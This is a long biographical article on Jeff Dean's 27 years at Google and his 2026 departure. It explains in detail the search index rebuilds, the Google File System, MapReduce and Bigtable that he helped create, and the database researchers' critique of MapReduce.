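# Jeff Dean's 27 years at Google and his departure in August 2026

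## Who Jeff Dean is and which posts he held at Google

Jeff Dean (born 1968) is an American computer scientist who worked at Google from mid-1999 until 6 August 2026. He joined when the company had a couple of dozen employees and helped write the software behind its search engine and data centers. He later co-founded its deep learning team, and when he left he was Google's chief scientist and a technical co-lead of Gemini, its family of large AI models. Sanjay Ghemawat, who had written code with him for more than two decades, left at the same time, as did the AI researchers Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. GeekWire reported that the four left to start a company called Discovery Loop.

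This exit was unusual among senior departures from AI companies because Dean and Ghemawat had worked on both the systems that made Google a search company and the ones that made it an AI company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the memo that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published with Hassabis to announce the change, Pichai credited the pair with helping to drive both transitions. The published work supports that credit, although farewell memos tend to be generous.

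### Education and early career

Dean earned a degree in computer science and economics from the University of Minnesota in 1990. He wrote two honors theses there, one on training neural networks in parallel and one on the economic impact of HIV/AIDS, as he says in *Jeffrey Dean*, his biography on Google's research site. Vipin Kumar, still a professor at Minnesota, supervised the neural network thesis, according to the university's *Computer Science Alumnus & Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Returned to Campus*.

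A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically. The program repeatedly makes a prediction about an example, measures its error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If E is the total error and w is one parameter, each step replaces w with w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size and the derivative ∂E/∂w measures how fast the error changes as w changes. Backpropagation, the method in Dean's thesis, computes the derivatives for all the parameters in one backward pass through the network, from output to input.

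The thesis covered two ways to divide this work among the 32 processors of a single parallel machine. Dean described both in a February 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. The first, now called data parallelism, gives every processor a full copy of the network and a different batch of examples. This works because the total error is a sum over examples, so each processor can compute the derivatives for its own batch and the machine can then add them up. The second, model parallelism, places different parts of the network on different processors and passes the examples from one to the next. It becomes necessary once a network is too big for one processor's memory.

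Synced's *Jeff Dean's 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018), published after Dean posted a link to the thesis, gives the length as eight pages. Dean remembered four, followed by thirty pages of C code. He had expected 32 processors to be enough to train very good networks, but he told Patel that the field needed about a million times more computing power before neural networks began to work on real problems.

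Dean spent 1990 and 1991 at the World Health Organization writing software to model and forecast the AIDS pandemic. He then studied compilers under Craig Chambers at the University of Washington, where he finished his doctorate in 1996. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a processor can execute, and Dean worked on making programs in object-oriented languages run faster. In these languages, the same command, such as "compute the area", can run different code depending on whether the object is a circle or a square. Looking up the right code on every call takes time. A compiler that examines the whole program can often determine in advance that only one version can apply, and leave out the lookup.

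From 1996 to 1999 Dean worked at Digital Equipment Corporation's Western Research Laboratory in Palo Alto. He built profiling tools, which measure where a running program spends its time, and helped design processor hardware for the same purpose. He also worked on finding information on the web. The best available source for the details is a copy of his CV on the profile site Lessie AI, which is weak evidence. It describes methods for finding related web pages from the links between them, and the laboratory passed these methods on to the AltaVista search engine. It also lists a job that the Google biography leaves out. For about six months in 1999, Dean worked at mySimon, a comparison-shopping start-up, where he wrote a crawler (a program that fetches web pages) and a searchable index of products. If the CV is right, he had built a small search engine before he joined Google. He told Patel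 that he had approached Google himself.

### Clusters, distributed systems and accelerators

Dean told University of Washington graduates in June 2026 that the field had crossed the million-fold threshold around 2012, GeekWire reported. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, a common rule of thumb for those decades, the 22 years from 1990 to 2012 would have brought between 14 and 15 doublings, a gain of about 26,000 times. The remaining factor of roughly 40 had to come from using more processors at once or building chips better suited to the job, and Google did both.

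A cluster is a group of many ordinary computers, connected by a network, that work together as one large machine. If each computer fails on average once in three years, a cluster of a thousand will have a failure nearly every day, and a job that needs all thousand for a week will almost never finish without interruption. A distributed system is software that runs on a cluster and keeps working when individual machines fail. It has to detect when a machine has failed, keep copies of its data elsewhere and give the unfinished work to another machine, preferably without the programmer having to think about any of this.

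An accelerator is a chip better suited to neural networks than a general-purpose processor. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which need not be very precise. An accelerator devotes much more of its area to multipliers than a general-purpose processor does. Graphics processors (GPUs) turned out to be good at this work, and Google designed its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which has run in its data centers since 2015.

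Both parts of Dean's training reappear in his work at Google. His thesis dealt with how to split the training of one network across many processors, and Google Brain took up the same problem in 2011 with thousands of machines instead of 32 processors. The link to compilers is looser. With MapReduce, and later TensorFlow, a programmer describes a computation and the system works out how to run it efficiently on many machines, much as a compiler does for one machine. Profiling applies directly, since the first step in speeding up any system is to find out where the time goes.

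### The posts

| From | Post | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1999 | Engineer | Search, advertising and the shared software underneath them |
| By 2018 | Senior Fellow | The top rank on Google's engineering ladder, which only Dean and Ghemawat held in 2018 |
| 2012 | Leader of Google Brain | Head of the deep learning team he had co-founded in 2011 |
| April 2018 | Head of Google's AI division | Manager of a research organisation much larger than Brain |
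| April 2023 | Chief scientist of Google | Scientific lead for two research units, reporting to Pichai |
| 2023 | Technical co-lead of Gemini | One of the few people jointly directing the technical work on the models |

These posts overlapped, and Dean held the rank of Senior Fellow alongside his other jobs. In April 2018 Google split the role of John Giannandrea, who had run both search and AI. Meyer (2018) reported in *Apple Just Poached Google's AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter* that Dean got AI and Ben Gomes got search, and Engadget (2018) added that Dean would keep his position at Brain. He had given up that position by 2023, when Zoubin Ghahramani was leading the team, according to AI Business' *Google Moves to Consolidate AI Brainpower*.

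When Dean became chief scientist in 2023, he gained a grander title and a direct line to the chief executive. Pichai called the job an "elevated role" in *Google DeepMind*, a memo he published with Hassabis. But Dean was also moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Advisor Perspectives' *Google Merges DeepMind, Brain Research Units as AI Race Intensifies* (2023). The memo asked him to head Google's most important technical AI projects, beginning with a series of multimodal models (models that handle images and sound as well as text), which became Gemini. By the time of the Patel interview, he and Noam Shazeer were two of Gemini's three co-leads.

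Dean was Google's chief scientist for a little over three years, from April 2023 to August 2026. He held other jobs there for more than 23 years before that, and for a good part of that time he was an engineer who did not run a research division. Coverage of his exit often combined his last title with his length of service, as when Fortune (2026) called him Google's "long-time chief scientist and a 27-year veteran". His post was separate from that of chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which Demis Hassabis took up as Dean left.

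Dean started at Google in August 1999, according to the copied CV, and his last day was 6 August 2026. Unless he started in the first days of August 1999, he worked there for slightly less than 27 years, not the "over 27 years" that Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported. Dean himself rounded to 27.

Google had somewhere between 20 and 30 employees when Dean joined, and the evidence doesn't allow a more precise figure. He told Patel there were 25 or 26 people and wrote 25 in his public farewell post, but said 20 in the June 2026 speech. *'Embrace every experience'* (2026), from the Allen School, the university's computer science school, describes him as one of the first 20 employees. Search Engine Roundtable gives his employee number as 30. That number could be higher than the headcount if Google numbered staff in order of hiring and didn't reuse the numbers of people who left, but it is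 hard to reconcile with his being among the first 20.

### Google Research, Google Brain, DeepMind and Alphabet

Several organisations recur in Dean's career. Alphabet has been Google's holding company since a reorganisation in 2015. Google Research is Google's general research division, and its work ranges from algorithms to quantum computing and health. Google Brain started in 2011 as a small deep learning project and became the best-known team in Google Research.

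Hassabis and his co-founders launched DeepMind in 2010, as Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, and Google bought it in 2014. After the 2015 reorganisation, DeepMind was a sister company of Google under Alphabet, so for years Alphabet had two large AI laboratories, one run by Dean and the other by Hassabis.

In April 2023 Pichai moved Brain out of Google Research and combined it with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. The rest of Google Research continued under James Manyika. Dean became chief scientist of both units but did not lead either, which is why some biographies place him at Google DeepMind and others at Google as a whole.

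### Whose work it was

Dean did all the work he is famous for as part of a team, often a very large one. The impression that he did it alone comes partly from colleagues' admiration. Shazeer, who joined Google in 2000 and had Dean as his mentor, told Patel that Dean knew everything at the company "because he had basically written everything", and Dean took this as the compliment it was.

Dean's biography describes his role more carefully, in terms that vary by system. He was one of three people who designed and built Google's first advertising server. He describes himself as one of the primary designers and implementors of the initial TensorFlow system, and as one of the original designers and implementors of Pathways. When Google Translate switched to neural networks, he was "one of many who helped". Ghemawat's share is harder to separate from Dean's because the two worked so closely. The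 Association for Computing Machinery gave them its 2012 Prize in Computing jointly.

The biography also has a long entry for research leadership, which covers steering the teams and choosing directions "with many others". That entry includes the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Dean's team produced it while he led Google Brain, but he is not an author of the paper that introduced it. Designing a system, contributing to it and running the group that made it are different kinds of credit. Determining which kind he earned in each period of his career requires checking the papers, author lists and colleagues' accounts.

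## 1999 to 2003: rebuilding Google's search engine with Sanjay Ghemawat

When Dean joined Google, he shared an office in downtown Palo Alto with Urs Hölzle, who ran engineering. In *Trillions of Questions, No Easy Answers*, a film about Google's search engine, Hölzle recalled that the job title on his first business card was "Search Engine Mechanic". He said that everything was broken and that the work was to fix whatever was most broken. Dean told Patel that in his first four or five years at Google, he was one of a handful of people working on search, crawling and indexing.

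Dean noted in a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, that Google never published a paper on the origins of its search engine. The fullest account is his 2009 keynote, *Challenges in Building Large-Scale Information Retrieval Systems*, at a conference on web search and data mining. He presented it as joint work with "many, many people" and rarely specified in his slides who did what.

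### Crawling, indexing and serving

A web search engine works in three stages. It crawls the web to collect pages, indexes them by rearranging their text so that software can look up words quickly, and serves results for people's queries.

Google's crawler of 1998 and 1999 started from a few web addresses, fetched those pages and added their links to a queue, repeating the process until it had enough pages. The difficult parts were keeping the load on each site low, handling machine failures and deciding which pages to fetch first. One way to set the order was PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance, which is based on how many other pages link to it and gives more weight to links from pages with high scores.

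The indexing stage produces an inverted index, which lists the pages on which each word appears. Suppose the whole web consisted of three pages:

- Page 1: "new york restaurants"
- Page 2: "barcelona restaurants"
- Page 3: "new restaurants in york"

Its inverted index would look like this, with each entry giving the page and then the word's position on it:

| Word | Occurrences (page:position) |
|---|---|
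| barcelona | 2:1 |
| in | 3:3 |
| new | 1:1, 3:1 |
| restaurants | 1:3, 2:2, 3:2 |
| york | 1:2, 3:4 |

For the query "new york", the software reads two lists and keeps pages 1 and 3, which appear on both. It never processes page 2. The positions show that "york" directly follows "new" only on page 1, which is a good reason to rank that page higher. Google's original index also stored attributes of each occurrence, such as font size and whether the word was in the title.

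*Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) described how Google served a query. Index servers found the matching pages, scored them and returned an ordered list of numbers identifying them. Document servers then fetched the text of those pages and extracted a title and a short passage containing the search words. Meanwhile, the web server sent the query to a spelling checker and an advertising server, then combined all the answers into one results page. Dean had helped to build the first version of the advertising server, but the article does not go into how the server chose advertisements.

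### What broke as Google grew

Between 1999 and 2001, Google's index grew from about 50 million pages to more than a billion. Queries were increasing by about 20% a month, or about ninefold a year, and a partnership with Yahoo doubled the traffic overnight in July 2000. Google kept adding machines, but Dean estimated that the software also had to become 10 to 30% more efficient every month.

The indexing system could not keep up with this. It was a batch job built from simple Unix tools, and it had no real checkpoints (saved states from which a job can resume after a crash), so it recovered poorly from machine failures. Dean told Patel that a new index came out about once a month, or after two months if something went wrong.

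Installing the new index was awkward too. At first, engineers waited until traffic was low, took some of the servers offline and copied the new index onto them. Later they copied it to the inner half of each hard disk while the servers still answered queries from the old index on the outer half, where data could be read faster. They then switched to the new index, wiped the old one and copied the new one to the faster half. That left the inner half free for shortcuts, such as a ready-made list of the pages containing both "new" and "york".

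Faulty memory caused the strangest failures. Google's early machines had no parity bits, which are extra bits that reveal when another bit has changed by accident, and no error-correcting memory, which can repair such a change. One flipped bit can turn the letter A, stored as 01000001, into C, stored as 01000011. Building an index involves sorting enormous numbers of records, and a damaged record ends up in the wrong place. Dean said that a terabyte of data came out of a sort "mostly sorted", and that sorting it again left it mostly sorted in a different way. Luu's *Why use ECC?* reports that the symptoms in 1999 included a search index that returned effectively random results.

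Google's engineers responded with a new file format that stored each small record with a checksum, a short number computed from the record's data. When a program reads the record, it computes the number again, and a mismatch means the data has changed. The program can then skip the damaged record and continue from the next intact one. An index of hundreds of millions of pages can lose a few records without anyone noticing, but one bad record that stops the whole job sets the work back by weeks. The method can't detect data that was corrupted before the program computed the checksum.

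Dean dated these problems to 1998 and 1999, so some of them began before he arrived. He credited the new format to "us" without naming anyone.

### Splitting the index across machines

A typical query in 2003 read hundreds of megabytes of data and took tens of billions of processor cycles, according to Barroso and colleagues. A processor running at one billion cycles a second would need at least ten seconds, so Google had to divide each query among many machines to answer it in a fraction of a second.

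A search engine can split its index across machines by word or by document. Splitting by word would put the complete lists for "barcelona", "in" and "new" on one machine and those for "restaurants" and "york" on another. A query with K words involves at most K machines, but they have to combine their lists over the network, and the list for a common word can be enormous. Splitting by document gives each machine a complete index of its share of the pages. Every machine must work on every query, but each finds its matches independently and returns only a short list of its best results.

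Google split its index by document, which increased disk activity. A spinning disk has to move its read head into position before it can read anything. This movement, called a seek, takes around ten milliseconds, and each search word required at least one seek on every machine involved. With the index in N pieces, a query of K words needed about K × N seeks, compared with about K if Google had split the index by word.

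Engineers call each piece of the index a shard. Google kept several copies of every shard on different machines, adding shards as the web grew and copies as traffic grew. If a machine failed, its queries went to another copy, so Google lost some capacity but no part of the index. Google also put cache servers in front of the index to store the answers to recent queries. These typically handled 30 to 60% of requests, but capacity dropped sharply whenever a new index made the stored answers obsolete.

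Because the software tolerated failures, Google could buy cheap hardware. Barroso and colleagues compared two systems on sale around 2002. A rack of 88 ordinary PCs, with 176 processors and 176 gigabytes of memory, cost about $278,000. A high-end server with eight processors and 64 gigabytes of memory cost about $758,000. The server cost about 60 times as much per processor and more than seven times as much per gigabyte of memory. By 2003 Google was running more than 15,000 ordinary PCs.

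### Moving the index into memory

In early 2001 Google stopped reading its index from disk and kept all of it in memory. In the example Dean gave to Latent Space, a data center had 1,200 machines holding 20 copies of the index on disk, with each copy split into 60 shards, one per machine. Google had bought most of those machines to handle traffic. The engineers calculated that one full copy of the index would fit into the machines' combined memory.

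The index fit in memory because there were enough machines to share it. The same design would have been impractical a couple of years earlier. An index fits once the machines' combined spare memory equals its size, so with 1,200 machines, each needed room for only 1/1,200 of the index. With three copies of each shard instead of 20, there would have been 180 machines, and each would have needed more than six times as much memory.

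Reading from memory takes roughly a hundred-thousandth as long as a disk seek, so searches became much faster, especially the slowest ones. Queries made up of common words, such as "circle of life", had previously required reading gigabytes from disk because those words have very long lists.

Moving the index into memory also improved the results. With 60 shards on disk, a three-word query required at least 180 seeks and a 50-word query 3,000, so Google had to limit the number of search terms. With the index in memory, its software could expand a short query to 50 terms, for example by adding "restaurants", "cafe" and "bistro" to "restaurant". Dean described this to Latent Space as an early step towards matching what people meant and not just the words they typed.

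It also created new problems. A query now involved more than a thousand machines instead of a few dozen, and the slowest one could hold up the answer. If each machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being busy with something else, a query to 60 machines is delayed about 6% of the time, and a query to 1,200 about 70%. Routine maintenance jobs running at random times caused such delays for a while. Google also now had only one or a few copies of each page's index data, so it made extra copies for important pages. And a "query of death", one that triggered a bug and crashed the software, could now take down every index server at once.

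Levy, in *In the Plex*, credits Dean and Ghemawat with developing the compression that let Google put its index in memory. One standard technique is to store the gaps between page numbers instead of the numbers. The list 1000, 1003, 1010 becomes 1000, 3, 7, and small numbers take up less space. While it was still using disks, Google adopted an index format that combined this technique with other encodings and cut the size of the index by about 30%.

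That format was slow to decode, which mattered more once the disk was no longer the bottleneck. Google's engineers packed numbers in groups of four for a later version, with one extra byte giving the length of each. A machine could decode about 400 million numbers a second this way, compared with 180 million in a common older format. Dean concluded from such changes that engineers should design a system for about ten times its current load and plan to rewrite it before the load reaches a hundred times. Google made seven significant revisions to its search system in ten years.

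The keynote's comparison of 1999 with 2009 covers a longer period than these early rewrites, but it gives a sense of the scale. Slides and Microsoft's *Lecture Notes* on the talk together yield these figures:

| Measure | 1999 | 2009 | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | About 70 million | Many billions | 100 times more |
| Queries per day | Not given | Not given | 1,000 times more |
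| Information kept per page | Not given | Not given | 3 times more |
| Delay before an update | Months | Minutes | 10,000 times shorter |
| Average response time | Under 1 second | Under 0.2 seconds | 5 times shorter |
| Computing power (number of machines × speed) | Not given | Not given | 1,000 times more |

Dean's rule of thumb was that the index servers' work grows with the number of queries times the number of pages. By that measure, it grew about 100,000-fold, while computing power grew 1,000-fold. Software had to make up most of the remaining factor of 100 while also delivering answers five times faster. The largest change was in how quickly the index could be updated. Dean told Latent Space that Google eventually built a system that could update any page in the index in under a minute, which mattered because a month-old index is of little use to someone searching for news.

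### The Google File System

To store all this data on cheap machines, Google built the Google File System, a distributed system that spreads very large files across a cluster. Sanjay Ghemawat, Howard Gobioff and Shun-Tak Leung presented the design in *The Google File System* (2003), which Dean did not co-author.

The paper starts from the premise that in a system of hundreds or thousands of cheap storage machines, some are always broken. Boing Boing (2003) reproduced the passage, which lists failures of disks, memory, networks and power supplies, as well as software bugs and human mistakes.

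Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe how the system works. It cuts each file into chunks of 64 megabytes and keeps every chunk on at least three machines. A separate machine, the master, records which chunks make up each file and where the copies are. To read a file, a program gets the locations from the master and then fetches the data directly from the storage machines, so that the master doesn't become a bottleneck.

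The large chunks keep the directory small. Each chunk needs about 64 bytes of directory information, a millionth of its size, so the directory for a petabyte of files (a million gigabytes) is about one gigabyte. The master can hold that in memory, so it can look up locations quickly. It also checks for dead machines and corrupted copies, and the system can replace lost or corrupted copies from those that remain.

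Many programs can add records to the end of the same file at once. If a write fails on one copy of the data, the program tries again, which can leave duplicate records in the copies where the first attempt worked. Programs using the system have to handle these duplicates. The single master was a more serious weakness. According to course notes from MIT, someone had to step in to replace a failed master, which made recovery slow, and Google's successor system, Colossus, apparently divides the master's job among several machines.

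MapReduce and Bigtable, which Dean and Ghemawat later developed with colleagues, used the file system for storage. By 2004 Google's search servers were also loading their data from it.

### How Dean and Ghemawat worked together

Dean and Ghemawat had begun working together before Google, when Ghemawat was at Digital Equipment Corporation's Systems Research Center, close to Dean's laboratory. They collaborated there on a Java compiler and a profiling tool. Ghemawat's doctorate at MIT was on managing storage for databases, so he started on the file system with more background in the subject than Dean had.

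At Google, Dean and Ghemawat often programmed as a pair, sharing one computer. In this practice, one person types while the other follows along, catches mistakes and thinks about what comes next, and they swap roles as they go. Willison (2018), in *31st December 2018*, called the *New Yorker*'s December 2018 profile of the two "a very compelling case study" in pair programming.

Colleagues' remarks do not settle who contributed what. Shazeer, who credited Dean with writing basically everything, arrived only at the end of 2000, after much of the early repair work. Author lists are a better guide, though a rough one, because they record who wrote a paper and not who wrote the code. Dean and Ghemawat worked closely together, but of the two, only Dean is listed on the 2003 article about the search cluster, and only Ghemawat on the file system paper. Levy credits both men with the compression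 behind the in-memory index.

Dean became the more famous of the two, partly through the "Jeff Dean facts", a list of jokes modeled on those about the actor Chuck Norris. In one, he speeds up light over a weekend. The list shows how much his colleagues admired him, though Dean told Patel it was an April Fool's joke of theirs that had got out of hand.

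## 2003 to 2013: MapReduce, Bigtable and Spanner

By early 2003 Dean, Ghemawat and their colleagues had written hundreds of programs to process Google's data. One might build the inverted index, and another might count the pages on each site. The calculations were mostly simple, but each had to run on hundreds or thousands of machines, and the code for dividing the work and coping with failures made the calculation hard to follow. In February 2003 Dean and Ghemawat wrote the first version of MapReduce, a library that divided the work and handled failures for every program.

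In *MapReduce*, Dean and Ghemawat (2004) traced the idea to the map and reduce operations of Lisp, one of the oldest programming languages. They are the paper's only authors, so Dean's share of the work is easier to identify than in the later systems, although they didn't explain how they divided it. They thanked Josh Levenberg for extending the interface that programmers used, and Percy Liang and Olcan Sercinoglu for the software that assigned jobs to machines.

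### How MapReduce works

The programmer writes two functions. Map takes a piece of input and produces a list of key-value pairs. Reduce takes one key, together with all the values that share it, and merges them:

- map(k1, v1) → list(k2, v2)
- reduce(k2, list(v2)) → list(v2)

To count the words on the three web pages from the indexing example, Map goes through each page and emits every word with the number 1.

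| Page | Text | Output of map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | new york restaurants | (new, 1), (york, 1), (restaurants, 1) |
| 2 | barcelona restaurants | (barcelona, 1), (restaurants, 1) |
| 3 | new restaurants in york | (new, 1), (restaurants, 1), (in, 1), (york, 1) |

The library then sends all pairs with the same word to the same reduce task. To choose the task, it computes a number called a hash from each key and takes the remainder after dividing by R, the number of reduce tasks. For example, if R is 2 and the hash is the number of letters, words with an even number of letters go to task 0 and the others go to task 1. Each task sorts its pairs by word and adds up the values for each word.

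| Reduce task | Input after sorting | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | in: [1]; york: [1, 1] | in 1, york 2 |
| 1 | barcelona: [1]; new: [1, 1]; restaurants: [1, 1, 1] | barcelona 1, new 2, restaurants 3 |

This program builds an inverted index of the three pages if map emits each word's page and position instead of the number 1, and reduce sorts the list instead of adding it up.

On a cluster, the library splits the input into M pieces, usually of 16 to 64 megabytes, and starts copies of the program on many machines. One copy, the master, assigns the M map tasks and R reduce tasks to the others, called workers. To avoid sending data over the network, the master tries to give each map task to a machine whose disk already holds that piece of the input. This is often possible because the Google File System stores its data on the same machines.

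A map worker writes its pairs to its local disk in R regions, one per reduce task. Each reduce worker then collects its regions from all the map workers' disks, a step known as the shuffle. In a word count, a large map task would send thousands of copies of (the, 1) to the same reduce task. To avoid this, the programmer can have each map worker add up its own counts first, which doesn't affect the total.

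### Failures and slow machines

Limiting programmers to two functions made it easy to recover from failures. If map and reduce always give the same output for the same input, the library can rerun any task without changing the result.

The master regularly checks that each worker responds. If one stops responding, the master gives its unfinished tasks to other workers. It also repeats the map tasks that the worker completed, because their output is on the failed machine's disk. The output of completed reduce tasks is safe in the file system. When two workers run the same reduce task, each writes to a temporary file and renames it at the end, so the final file contains the output of only one of them. If the master failed, the 2004 version aborted the job. Dean and Ghemawat considered this acceptable because any single machine is unlikely to fail.

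Splitting a job into small tasks makes recovery from a machine failure faster. Google often ran 200,000 map tasks and 5,000 reduce tasks on 2,000 machines, or about 100 map tasks per machine, so when one machine failed, a hundred others could each repeat one of its map tasks. But the master's memory limits the number of tasks, because the master uses about one byte for every pairing of a map task with a reduce task. A job of this size has a billion pairings, which take up a gigabyte, and Google's machines had only two to four gigabytes each.

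A single slow machine could also delay a whole job, because the job wasn't finished until its last task was. A faulty disk could read at 1 megabyte a second instead of 30, and a bug that switched off processor caches once slowed some machines more than a hundredfold. When a job was nearly complete, the master started a second copy of each remaining task on another machine and accepted whichever copy finished first. These backup tasks typically increased the computing resources a job used by no more than a few percent.

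Dean and Ghemawat tested these mechanisms by sorting ten billion 100-byte records, about a terabyte, on a cluster of roughly 1,800 machines.

| Run | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 891 seconds | |
| Backup tasks switched off | 1,283 seconds | 44% longer |
| 200 of 1,746 workers killed partway through | 933 seconds | 5% longer |

In the run without backup tasks, all but five of the reduce tasks had finished after 960 seconds, and those five took another five minutes. The third run was less severe than a real disaster because Dean and Ghemawat killed only the worker programs, which the cluster's scheduler restarted at once on the same, healthy machines. They also described a harder case from ordinary operation, in which a job finished even though network maintenance cut off groups of 80 machines for several minutes at a time.

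The best published time for a similar sorting benchmark was 1,057 seconds. The comparison slightly favors MapReduce, because the distribution of the sort keys was built into its program. A general-purpose sort would have needed an extra pass over the data to determine that distribution.

### MapReduce spreads through Google

Google's main code repository contained no MapReduce programs in early 2003 and almost 900 by late September 2004. In the most important rewrite, the search indexing system became a sequence of five to ten MapReduce jobs. One phase shrank from about 3,800 lines of code to 700. A change that had taken a few months in the old system took a few days in the new one.

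Dean and Ghemawat published statistics for 29,423 of the MapReduce jobs that ran in August 2004. The average job used 157 machines, took just over ten minutes and lost 1.2 workers. Together the jobs used 79,186 machine-days, or about 2.2 machine-days for each worker lost. Hardware doesn't break nearly that often, so most of these losses must have had other causes, perhaps including software crashes and schedulers stopping one job to make room for another. MapReduce's ability to recover from failures was therefore useful even when the hardware was working.

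Dean and Ghemawat (2008) reported that Google's programmers had written more than 10,000 MapReduce programs by January 2008. Each day the company was running 100,000 jobs, about a hundred times as many as in 2004, and processing more than 20 petabytes of data.

### Bigtable

MapReduce is good at reading enormous files from beginning to end. It is a poor way to look up one user's settings or the latest copy of one web page. Google built Bigtable for such lookups and began using it in production in April 2005, after about seven person-years of work. Chang, Dean and colleagues (2006), in *Bigtable*, defined it as a sorted map:

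(row: string, column: string, time: 64-bit integer) → string

Bigtable returns a string of bytes for a given row name, column name and time, and the application interprets the bytes. Chang and colleagues gave the example of a table of web pages. The row for CNN's home page has a "contents" column, with a version for each time Google fetched the page, and a column for every site that links to CNN, containing the words of the link. Another row can have entirely different columns, and empty columns take up no space.

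Bigtable keeps rows in alphabetical order, so row names determine which data sit together. The web table reversed the names of sites, storing maps.google.com under com.google.maps, which put all of google.com's pages next to each other. This helped compression because pages from the same site share menus and footers. In one experiment, Bigtable's compression shrank such pages to a tenth of their size, compared with a third or a quarter for the common Gzip format.

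As a table grows, Bigtable splits it into tablets, each a continuous range of rows totaling about 100 to 200 megabytes. A machine called a tablet server typically handles between ten and a thousand tablets. A master assigns tablets to servers, but programs read and write data directly through the servers.

To find the right server, a program follows a chain of addresses. The first is in Chubby, a separate service that runs on five machines and stores small files and locks. That address points to a root tablet, which points to further address tablets, which point to the data. An address takes about a kilobyte, so a 128-megabyte address tablet holds 2²⁷ / 2¹⁰ = 2¹⁷ of them, or about 131,000. Two levels can therefore locate 2³⁴ tablets, about 17 billion. Programs store the addresses they have used, so they rarely need to repeat the search.

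A tablet server appends each change it receives to a log in the Google File System, then adds it to a sorted table in memory. Once that table reaches a certain size, the server writes it out as a sorted file, which it never modifies. To answer a read, the server merges the table in memory with the sorted files. It records a deletion as an entry that hides the older value. From time to time, the server combines several files into one, and a complete merge removes the deleted data.

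This design avoids searching the disk for the old value whenever a program makes a change. Chang and colleagues acknowledged that it resembles an earlier design, the log-structured merge tree. If a server fails, its sorted files are safe, and other servers can rebuild the in-memory table from the log. But each server keeps a single log for all its tablets, so if 100 machines took over one tablet each, they would all have to read the entire log. Bigtable sorts the log by tablet first, so that each machine reads only its own part.

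Bigtable reached this scale by leaving out major features of relational databases, the standard kind since the 1980s. Relational databases store data in tables with declared columns and types, can combine several tables using the query language SQL, and support transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Bigtable had no such query language, and it guaranteed all-or-nothing changes only within a single row. If a program moving $100 from one customer's row to another's crashed after subtracting the money from the first row, the $100 would be gone unless the programmer had written extra code to handle the crash.

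Chang and colleagues originally planned to support general transactions in Bigtable. They put them off because no application needed them right away, and later found that most applications needed only single-row transactions. They presented this as a lesson in not adding features too early.

In August 2006 Google had 388 Bigtable clusters with a total of about 24,500 tablet servers. Two-thirds of the clusters had fewer than 20 servers, and many were used for development and were often idle. Fourteen busy clusters together handled more than 1.2 million requests a second. The largest table Chang and colleagues listed held 800 terabytes of crawled web data in about a trillion cells. More than 60 Google products and projects used Bigtable, including Google Earth and Google Analytics.

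Performance did not grow in proportion to the number of machines. In a test with 500 times as many tablet servers, total throughput rose almost 300-fold for reads from memory but only about 100-fold for random reads from disk. Each disk read moved a 64-kilobyte block over the network to retrieve a single 1,000-byte value, and this traffic saturated the network links.

The Bigtable paper has nine authors: Fay Chang, Dean, Ghemawat, Wilson Hsieh, Deborah Wallach, Mike Burrows, Tushar Chandra, Andrew Fikes and Robert Gruber. The first five names are in alphabetical order, and so are the last four. This suggests a core group of five, including Dean, without a single leader, though the authors didn't explain the order. In 2011 Dean and Ghemawat released LevelDB, an open-source library that uses a similar design of logs and sorted files on a single machine.

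### The dispute with database researchers

In January 2008 two prominent database researchers, David DeWitt and Michael Stonebraker, attacked MapReduce as a throwback to the 1960s. In *MapReduce: A major step backwards*, they argued that its enthusiasts had ignored 40 years of research. They published the piece on a blog belonging to Vertica, a database company Stonebraker had co-founded, so they had a commercial interest as well as a scholarly one.

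A relational database stores a description of its data, called a schema, and rejects records that don't fit. DeWitt and Stonebraker complained that MapReduce had no such check, so one corrupted data set could silently break every program that read it. A programmer who wanted to use someone else's data also had to read that person's code to find out what the fields were. DeWitt and Stonebraker also thought it was a mistake to make people write out each step of a calculation. In SQL, the word count above is a single statement that groups the words and counts each group.

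DeWitt and Stonebraker also considered MapReduce slow. A database can use an index to find the employees who earn a given salary, while MapReduce reads every record. They also worried about the shuffle, because with 1,000 map tasks and 500 reduce tasks, the map workers create 500,000 files, and many reduce workers then try to read from the same disks at once. They estimated that the extra disk seeks could cut reading speed by a factor of more than 20.

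DeWitt and Stonebraker's charge that MapReduce was not new is a fair response to the hype about it, but a less fair criticism of the 2004 paper. For more than 20 years, Teradata had been selling databases that divided work among many machines in similar ways. But Dean and Ghemawat had described their model as a simplification of earlier ones, and claimed novelty mainly for an implementation that handled failures on thousands of processors. DeWitt and Stonebraker themselves called MapReduce's fault tolerance excellent.

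The following year, in *A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis* (Pavlo, Paulson et al., 2009), they and five colleagues compared Hadoop, an open-source version of MapReduce, with two parallel databases, one of them Vertica's. On a cluster of 100 machines, the databases were between 3.1 and 6.5 times faster on a variety of tasks, but took much longer to set up and load with data. The researchers also questioned whether many users needed thousands of machines, since eBay was managing 2.4 petabytes with a Teradata system of just 72.

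Dean and Ghemawat replied in January 2010 with *MapReduce: A Flexible Data Processing Tool*. They argued that the critics had treated the limits of one implementation as limits of the model. MapReduce could use an index if the underlying storage had one. For example, a job that read from Bigtable could request only the range of rows it needed. MapReduce also didn't have to read slow text files, as the Hadoop benchmark did. Google commonly used Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format for structured data that it had released as open source in 2008. The paper also named two advantages over parallel databases. MapReduce could work with data in any storage system without loading it into a database first, and it could recover from failures in the middle of a large job.

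The loading argument is good when someone wants to analyze a data set once or twice. It gets weaker the more often people query the same data, because they only have to load it into a database once.

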